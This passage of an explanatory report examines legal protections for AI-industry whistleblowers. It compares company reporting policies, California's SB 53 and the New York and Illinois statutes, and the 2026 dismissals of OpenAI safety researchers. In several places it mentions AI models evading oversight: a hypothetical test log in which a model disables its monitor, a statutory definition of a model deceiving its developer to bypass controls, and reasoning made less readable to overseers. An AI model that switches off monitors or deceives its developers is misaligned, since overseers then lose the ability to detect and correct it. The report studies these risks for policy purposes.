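| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and others providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns |
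| Who investigates | Compliance, human resources or security staff; safety concerns get a separate review | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | An internal team that can open a case without management's approval |
| Anonymity | Yes; the company can send questions through the reporting line | Yes, through an outside provider, NAVEX | Yes, but the person must check back for questions |
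| Appeal against the outcome | None stated | None found by the Future of Life Institute | Partial; details not public |

OpenAI treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, then appoints an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. When an employee reports a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may refer the concern to a board committee, but under the policy this is not a formal investigation. Nora would get an investigation if she reported that her company had illegally left a result out of its risk report, but only a review if she reported that the model was too dangerous to release. The distinction is defensible, since forecasts of danger are hard to check, but it lets the company's managers make the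 final decision on hazards that break no law.

Anthropic's reporting process also has a weakness in its independence. When the company first published its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. The president, who handles complaints about him, is also a co-founder. The Future of Life Institute found that the 2026 version had no separate route for reports about senior executives. Google staff, by contrast, can write to the audit committee of Alphabet's board about the chief executive and other top managers, anonymously if they wish.

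The details in a report may identify its author even when the anonymous reporting technology works. OpenAI says it cannot trace people who use its anonymous line, but if only three engineers saw a test, a detailed report about it narrows the search to those three.

The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Anthropic's whistleblowing policies at 5.7 out of 10, Google's at 5.6 and OpenAI's at 5.4. Differences this small mean little, because the institute relied partly on what companies said about themselves and gave OpenAI no points for two-way anonymous communication, even though OpenAI's policy describes it. All nine companies it rated scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

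Even a good company policy may not protect whistleblowers in court. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits the company with improvements but warns that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights. Most US technology workers are employed "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI also points out that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally, but this statistic probably overstates the danger of internal channels. By AIWI's own figures, about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally carried no extra risk.

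### What employees think of these systems

There is little evidence from employees. *AI Companies*, an AIWI campaign page urging firms to publish their policies, reports that many of the current and former insiders the group interviewed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to the group's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, but not dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on how to report.

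AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions are probably more worried than their colleagues. The answers show that distrust exists at these companies but not how common it is. Companies could find out at little cost by running the anonymous survey that the Future of Life Institute suggests, with the aim that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

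AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. The study does not prove that reporting channels prevent trouble, because well-run firms may attract more reports, but it is evidence against treating a high number of complaints as a bad sign.

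### Which restrictions security justifies

Security justifies a strict ban on copying model weights, publishing details that would help an attacker, or exposing users' conversations. Such a ban would do little to hinder whistleblowers, because hardly any report about a hazard needs the weights as evidence. Even the Right to Warn signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

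Security does not justify making staff promise never to criticise the company, threatening their vested pay, requiring them to ask permission before speaking to an official, or hiding that such terms exist, because none of these practices makes model weights harder to steal.

Test logs are a harder case, because others might learn from Nora's log how to make a model disable its monitor. A company can reasonably object if she posts it online, but it has much less reason to object if she gives it to an official in confidence. OpenAI and Google make roughly this distinction. They told the Future of Life Institute that their confidentiality clauses limit public disclosure but not reports to regulators. Anthropic, which publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, said its agreements contain nothing that could deter disclosures about AI risk.

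OpenAI still allows non-disparagement agreements when the promise is mutual. The person who signs may be giving up the chance to warn the public about a hazard, in exchange for the company's promise not to criticise them.

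## Protection against retaliation in California, New York and Illinois

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, legal protection for employees who report hazards depends mainly on two sections of the state's Labor Code.

Section 1102.5 applies to every industry and protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Section 1107.1, which took effect in January 2026 under SB 53, applies only to frontier developers. It protects covered employees who report a violation or a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The table compares the two sections, using FindLaw's statutory text and LawAI's analysis.

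| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A catastrophic risk that puts the public in specific and substantial danger, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Whom they may tell | Any government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager above them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
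| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause to believe it |

An employee with reasonable cause keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong. A frontier developer also may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting under either section.

Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The answer depends on the term "critical safety incident", which the definitions on FindLaw limit to four events:

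1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

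LawAI suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, because the first event includes stolen weights. A narrow reading could cover only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employers must either display a notice of these rights at work or send each covered employee a written notice every year. A company that sends written notices has to decide who is covered, so receiving one is good evidence that the company considered the employee covered.

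### Testing the thresholds

Suppose an engineer believes that a model could help someone release a toxin that would kill 49 people. That counts as a catastrophic risk only if the release would also cause over $1 billion in damage, because the toll does not exceed 50. In practice the cutoff is less abrupt, because serious injuries count as well as deaths, and most releases that killed 49 people would also injure others.

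The threshold applies to the size of the possible incident, not its expected toll. A 10% chance of 490 deaths and a certainty of 49 deaths have the same expected toll, but only the first could qualify. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the statute gives no minimum probability. An engineer who feared a 1% chance of thousands of deaths would have to guess whether a judge would consider that risk material.

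The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model gave three unrelated groups expert help with chemical weapons, and each group's attack injured 20 people, the total would be 60 but no single attack would pass the threshold. LawAI warns that employees might be unable to report such a risk. Employees could argue that one careless release caused all three attacks, but the statute does not define "incident".

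A cyberattack meets the definition only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital network, the attack falls outside the definition however many patients die. But expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if people carry out the attack. If a gang gives an AI agent a target for a cyberattack and leaves it alone for a week, a court would have to decide whether choosing the target amounts to meaningful oversight.

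The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin objects to this in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), pointing out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health.

A contractor who runs a developer's safety tests has the weakest position, since both sections protect only employees. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is an employee. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers on Mondaq, warns that the state defines "employee" and joint employment broadly. But the contractor would have to convince a court that she is an employee before it considered whether the company had retaliated.

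An employee whom section 1107.1 does not protect may still be able to use section 1102.5 if she can identify a law that was broken. One such law could be SB 53, which requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to follow their own published safety frameworks. An engineer at one of these companies who is worried about the criminal gang, for instance, could check whether the company's framework promised to block such attacks and whether the company failed to keep that promise.

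### Which companies are frontier developers

Employees can invoke section 1107.1 only if their employer has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations that makes it a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also passed the revenue threshold. The sponsor of Illinois's AI law assumed a wider reach. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks* lists both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of covered models.

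On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because a single model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan did not say that every released model was below it or discuss unreleased ones. The count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

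Once a company qualifies, California's definition of catastrophic risk covers all its foundation models (broad, general-purpose models), including those below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a smaller Claude model. But if no Anthropic model had ever passed that threshold, the company's safety staff would have no protection under section 1107.1, however capable its models were. Kaplan's figures suggest that staff at other companies could lack protection for this reason, because developers can now build very strong models with less computing than the legislature expected.

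Employees may soon find it easier to check whether their employer is covered. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed. California requires no such statement. A developer that believes it is below the threshold will not appear on either list, so an employee who suspects otherwise would still need to know how much computing it had used.

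### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. The developer must send an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and on any action taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a complaint from the company's leaders, and directors who have read a warning cannot later claim they were unaware of it.

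SB 53 requires only that the anonymous reporting process be "reasonable". LawAI points out that a company might let the process be run by its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The law does not forbid companies from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report. This is easier if only covered employees can use the process, because the company has fewer people to suspect.

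An employee may use the anonymous system if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported suspicion therefore uses the system properly, but could have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires her.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for making a report, so California uses the contributing-factor test. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, even if it was not the main reason. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons if she had not made the report.

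Suppose Nora's company fires her three weeks after she contacts the Attorney General, and says it did so because she copied confidential files to her own laptop. An email in which her manager complains about her contacting the state would probably satisfy the first step. If the judge then thinks it 60% likely that the company would have fired her anyway, the company loses. That likelihood would meet the ordinary civil standard, but the company needs clear and convincing evidence, which requires a much higher probability. It would have a better chance if it could show that it had fired other people for copying files. If the files were the evidence she gave the state, the company would struggle to show that its reason was independent of her report.

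Employees who report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5 benefit from the same test. Any retaliation claim over the three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 would also raise the question of whether the company would have dismissed the employees anyway.

A covered employee can ask a county superior court for a temporary order before the final judgment, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether refusing the order would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. An engineer whose visa depends on her job would benefit especially from an order that quickly restored it.

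The Labor Commissioner can also fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. The maximum penalty for other violations of SB 53, such as failing to publish a required document, is $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for retaliation.

A lawsuit is a greater deterrent, especially if the employee can recover lost equity. But section 1107.1 mentions only injunctions and legal fees. Luskin objects that it does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it lets companies enforce arbitration agreements. LawAI and the law firm's advice on Mondaq both assume that employees can claim damages. They are probably right, because the section adds its remedies to those available under other state laws. Luskin herself notes that Californians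 can already sue under common (judge-made) law if they are fired for a reason that violates public policy.

### What happens to a report

Nora can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and staff will refer her call to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. According to the bill's summary, the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts a covered employee's report from public-records requests. But LawAI found no general requirement that officials keep her identity confidential or accept anonymous reports.

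If Nora reports that the company published a misleading risk report, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company published her result in full and released the model anyway, she can still make a protected report of catastrophic risk, but LawAI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. She could instead report to a federal authority, but no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks, and it is unclear whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

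California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 showed that the Attorney General can seek more than penalties after an incident. The state also sought an injunction and an order to remove the alleged hazard. A court has much less basis to act on a warning about something that has not yet happened.

The Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents. It also receives summaries, usually every three months, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Those summaries could help officials test a whistleblower's claim, but OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. In early 2026 it had not yet released an official reporting mechanism and was giving companies interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

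Warning OES is also risky for an employee, because section 1107.1 does not list it among the authorities that covered employees may tell about a catastrophic risk. If Nora's company had broken no law and she sent her log to OES instead of the Attorney General, she could lose her protection. But she could safely report a suspected violation to OES, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

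Both offices need staff who can judge a technical warning. LawAI urges them to obtain specialist expertise and work closely together. The state may also get some help from outside auditors. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed new legislation on independent audits by mid-September 2026. Even with audits on a fixed schedule, the offices would still need an official who can read Nora's log the week it arrives.

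### Whether the protection is an illusion

The harshest criticism of SB 53 concerns changes that legislators made shortly before passing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that early drafts protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as every employee. Amendments in early September 2025 limited protection to a subset of employees, called "covered employees", and narrowed what they could report. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the article. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

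Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported an early draft, told Winshell that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the late changes. He defended the law as the first he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that might be legal. Winshell found several earlier examples, including federal laws for aviation and railways and California's health-care law.

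Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave a better defence. He said AI companies feared for their trade secrets, and that some people would misuse the law if it protected too many. But section 1107.1 protects reports to officials and managers, not leaks to the press. Contractors already know the secrets, so protecting their reports too would expose few more.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, which by definition concerns harm that has not happened yet. Winshell's comparison with other industries therefore overstates the law's weakness when it lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The four critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determine which employees are covered and what companies must report to the state, but they do not limit what a covered employee may report. She needs reasonable cause for her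 forecast, not proof. However, an engineer who warns that poor security could let someone steal a model's weights has no protection under section 1107.1 unless the theft could lead to a catastrophe or the company has broken SB 53.

The stronger reply to the critics is that SB 53 also helps the ordinary employees they describe as excluded. It made it illegal for large developers to publish materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, ignore their own safety frameworks or fail to report a critical safety incident. Any employee can now report such violations under section 1102.5. LawAI says this protects employees for the first time when they correct a company's statements about its safety framework and incident reports, though only if they do so to the authorities or within the company.

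How much this helps depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to stop a release after a certain test result, a junior engineer who sees it ignore that result can report a violation. If the framework says only that managers will consider the results, she may have no violation to report. The law protects people well against a company that breaks its promises, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it in those cases. The word fits better for contractors and for employees whose company promised very little.

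### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, is much broader. Since January 2022 it has protected people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or presents a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to JD Supra. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. It protects people who report to a supervisor or a public body, and people who refuse to take part in the dangerous conduct.

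New York's law treats former employees and many independent contractors as employees. Contractors qualify if they carry out work "in furtherance of an employer’s business enterprise" and are not employers themselves, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees Expand in New York*. Covered workers have two years to sue and can ask for a jury. Remedies can include pay for future lost earnings, punitive damages and a $10,000 civil penalty, according to Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law with Sweeping Amendments*.

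New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower clause. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had one, which covered contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. Amendments in March 2026 removed it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Section 740 already protects AI workers in New York, which limits what they lost, but they missed out on an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates like California's.

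New York may be better prepared to act on what insiders report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive companies' incident reports and can pass them to the Attorney General. Large developers will pay fees towards the office's costs. The office can also write further reporting rules, a power that California's law does not give its Office of Emergency Services.

### Illinois

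Illinois protects AI workers through two laws. Its general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Employees may report this to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds a whistleblower clause for frontier developers from January 2027. The clause closely follows California's section 1107.1, including its definition of a covered employee and its anonymous reporting channel.

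The table shows how California's catastrophic-risk clause and the broader New York and Illinois laws apply to the test cases. We assume that no law has been broken, that the California employee is a covered employee, and that the danger is specific enough to satisfy a court.

| Danger or person reporting | California, section 1107.1 | New York, section 740 | Illinois, Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|---|
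| A weapon that would harm 49 people | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A weapon that would harm 51 people | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Three attacks that would each harm 20 people | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A deadly cyberattack directed by a human | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| A contractor who runs the tests | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Usually protected | Only if a court treats her as an employee |

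Nora works in San Francisco, so California law governs her employment and she cannot choose a more protective state's law. California, where many of the leading developers' staff work, gives them less protection for reporting dangers that break no law than New York or Illinois would.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, improves on California's law by letting covered employees report a catastrophic risk to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General. But it is narrower than California's law because it ties catastrophic risk to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a danger from a smaller Claude model would not qualify.

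Its whistleblower clause also lacks an enforcement mechanism. It omits California's contributing-factor test, injunctions and legal fees. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for certain violations, or $3 million for repeat violations, but retaliation is not among them, and the Act does not give individuals a right to sue. A fired engineer would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended to protect good-faith reports that a developer had violated the new law.

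SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower clause is Section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but until the legislature fixes it, employees in Illinois cannot be certain that their reports will stay out of the public record.

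## The three dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside groups. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

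All three had campaigned to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text to find out why a model misbehaved. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve this safeguard, with Wang among the co-authors. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing less of it down.

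Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and was trying to broker a commitment among companies to keep models' reasoning readable. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

### A leak inquiry

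On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company opened an inquiry into who had leaked the information.

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, was one of the outside evaluators who had studied the Hugging Face attack. Some of the three had set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete their chats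 with him automatically. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. The three researchers deny it too, and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for being dismissed.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
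|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss his proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets before sharing it |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; no details, and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

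OpenAI has since said it had no problem with Wang's access itself, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had contacted outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside groups.

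OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about readable reasoning and remained committed to outside assessors. But its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said its inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

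OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what the further breach was. The researchers have not published their messages to Greenblatt, the proposal Balesni sent him or the permission he says he had. Some of the messages may no longer exist. The AI blogger thezvi, who mostly sides with the researchers, accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former staff in public.

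### Questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The lawmakers also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

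OpenAI had until 13 November to answer the letter. No reply appears to have become public by early December, and none of the three seems to have filed a lawsuit. OpenAI can ignore a letter from individual members of Congress because it is only a request. California's Attorney General had more power when he subpoenaed the company around the time of the dismissals, but his subpoena concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models.

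### Whether the researchers made a protected disclosure

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, pointed out that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside safety organisation (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would reserve judgement until he knew what the researchers had shared.

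The researchers' claim that outside contact was part of their job helps them rebut OpenAI's reason for firing them, but it does not answer Bullock's point. If executives approved Korbak's conversations with METR, OpenAI can hardly call them misconduct. Even with that approval, METR is not a government agency or a manager. To win a retaliation case, the researchers would also need a protected disclosure, and their best candidates are what they told people inside OpenAI.

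| What the researchers did | Who received it | Does California law protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni proposed in August that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning | Colleagues, a board member and a senior executive | Possibly, depending on what he said about the danger |
| Balesni shared an edited version | Greenblatt | No |
| Korbak discussed the Hugging Face investigation | METR and Greenblatt | No |
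| Korbak objected that METR would get too little access | People inside OpenAI | Only if he reported a breach of law or a specific catastrophic risk |
| Wang signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement | The public | Probably not, because it asked for a policy and reported no violation |
| All three wrote the October letter | OpenAI's board and safety committees | It cannot have caused dismissals that came a week earlier |

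Balesni's proposal went to a suitable person if the executive was above him or had authority to fix the problem. But Section 1102.5 is of little help with the proposal's subject, because no law forbids a company from building a model whose reasoning is hard to read. He would have a much better case if OpenAI had broken a promise in its safety framework to keep reasoning readable, since that would violate SB 53.

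Under section 1107.1, Balesni could rely on a warning of catastrophic risk instead, but the danger would have to be specific. He had written publicly that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans, which a court might find too general. His case would be stronger with evidence that a particular OpenAI model could escape its monitors and cause a mass-casualty attack. Balesni and Korbak have a good argument that they were covered employees, since both helped to investigate a loss of control over AI agents. Whether Wang was also covered depends on what her programme included.

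Section 1102.5 also forbids a company from punishing an employee because it believes the employee may go to the authorities. This would help the researchers if OpenAI's managers had feared that METR's findings would lead to a report to the state. Nothing made public so far suggests they did.

### The contributing-factor test

If the researchers are right and Balesni's proposal counts as a protected disclosure, he would first have to show that it contributed to his dismissal. He could do this by proving, for instance, that OpenAI took no action against employees who had used Signal with outsiders but had raised no concerns. If a senior executive had approved the contact and the document contained no secrets, OpenAI would then struggle to prove that it would have fired him even without the proposal.

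However, Balesni and Korbak's accounts of what managers told them are of little use at the first step. A jury that believed every word would conclude that OpenAI fired them for talking to outside safety organisations, which the law does not protect. They need evidence that their arguments inside the company also played a part. Korbak believes his did, because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

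Suppose OpenAI is right that the three gave outsiders details of its model designs. If their safety work had no influence on the decision to dismiss them, their claim fails at the first step and OpenAI has nothing to prove. If it had some influence, OpenAI would have to show what they disclosed, which rule they broke and how it had treated other people who broke the same rule. It has so far withheld that evidence, and a vague reference to a breach of trust would not be enough.

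OpenAI may also have suspected the wrong people in good faith. It was looking for a leaker, suspected Greenblatt and found that employees had been exchanging disappearing messages with him. In California, an employer can generally dismiss someone over a mistaken suspicion, as long as no protected disclosure contributed to the decision. The three could therefore have leaked nothing and still lose a case under the whistleblower statutes.

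They might instead sue for wrongful dismissal in breach of public policy. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, says about 45 states, including California, recognise this exception to at-will employment. He thinks it should cover an AI worker with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even without proof of a violation, according to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*. A court would still have to decide whether public policy protects a warning given to a private group.

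### Why motive is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI had already dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

OpenAI may have looked for a complaint so it could remove a critic, or she may have mistreated a colleague, and the order of events fits either account. The accusation against her was specific enough to check. An investigator could ask when the colleague first complained and whether the people handling his complaint knew about her objections. A complaint made before she opposed the product would support OpenAI's account. OpenAI's public accusation in the October dismissals is too general for outsiders to check this way.

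Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that three different reasons for the three simultaneous dismissals in October look like pretexts. This is weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because a single leak inquiry could uncover different violations by different people, and a company might hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody could warn the others. Wang's support for slowing AI development is also poor evidence of motive, since OpenAI's own chief scientist signed the same statement. The lack of any written explanation is stronger evidence, because an employer with a strong case has good reason to put it in writing, though its lawyers may advise against giving details.

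### Whether the law should protect disclosures to safety organisations

The argument for protecting insiders starts from the fact that companies choose what outside evaluators see. Suppose Nora's company invites an evaluator to review its tests but leaves out the one in which the model switched off its monitor. She could lawfully tell the Attorney General, but his office might not have anyone who understands the log. The evaluator would understand it at once, but the company could fire her for telling the evaluator about it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by whistleblower advocates and a former AI company insider, criticizes voluntary oversight because each company shares what it wants and hides the rest. The article appeared two weeks after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which promises outside audits.

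The dismissals may also frighten staff who kept their jobs. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from an interested party, but such fear would be reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive was, because its staff still do not know which conversations led to the three dismissals.

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures of this kind, and there are good reasons to agree. Anyone can found a safety organisation, and its staff owe the public no official duty of confidentiality and may later work for a rival developer. Details of a model's architecture could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an employee who revealed them by mistake could not take them back. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to federal agencies, the Attorney General,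 Congress and people inside the company, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025), but it does not extend to reports to private safety groups.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could protect an employee who speaks in confidence to an evaluator the company has engaged, about a matter the evaluator is assessing, but exclude disclosures of model weights and architectures. Anthropic has already given its employees a similar instruction for METR. They were told to share information with the evaluators, except in categories such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. Anthropic can change that instruction at any time, whereas a statute would give employees an enforceable right.

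OpenAI chose tighter terms for the four outside assessors it signed up on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three dismissed researchers objected that the arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Limits on publication are easier to defend than limits on conversation, because an evaluator who hears about a missing test in confidence can at least ask the company for it.

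Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that SB 53 does not protect evaluators, so a confidentiality agreement can stop one from warning a regulator. A rule that protected only Nora would therefore let her inform the evaluator, who might not be free to act.

The narrow rule would probably have protected Korbak's messages to METR, if they were about the Hugging Face investigation and revealed no model designs. It would not have covered the proposal Balesni sent to Greenblatt, which was not part of that investigation. Balesni would still have to rely on the permission he says OpenAI gave him.

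## Federal protection in the United States

Congress has usually protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin lists separate laws for nuclear workers in 1978, airline staff in 2000 and Wall Street employees in 2010. AI workers have no such law, so an engineer who wants federal protection must connect her warning to a wrong that an existing statute covers.

Some federal laws apply across industries, but they are narrow. One makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues point out that it does not cover people who go to Congress instead. It also does not protect someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law. Another law protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, which may help staff at AI companies that work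 for the government.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

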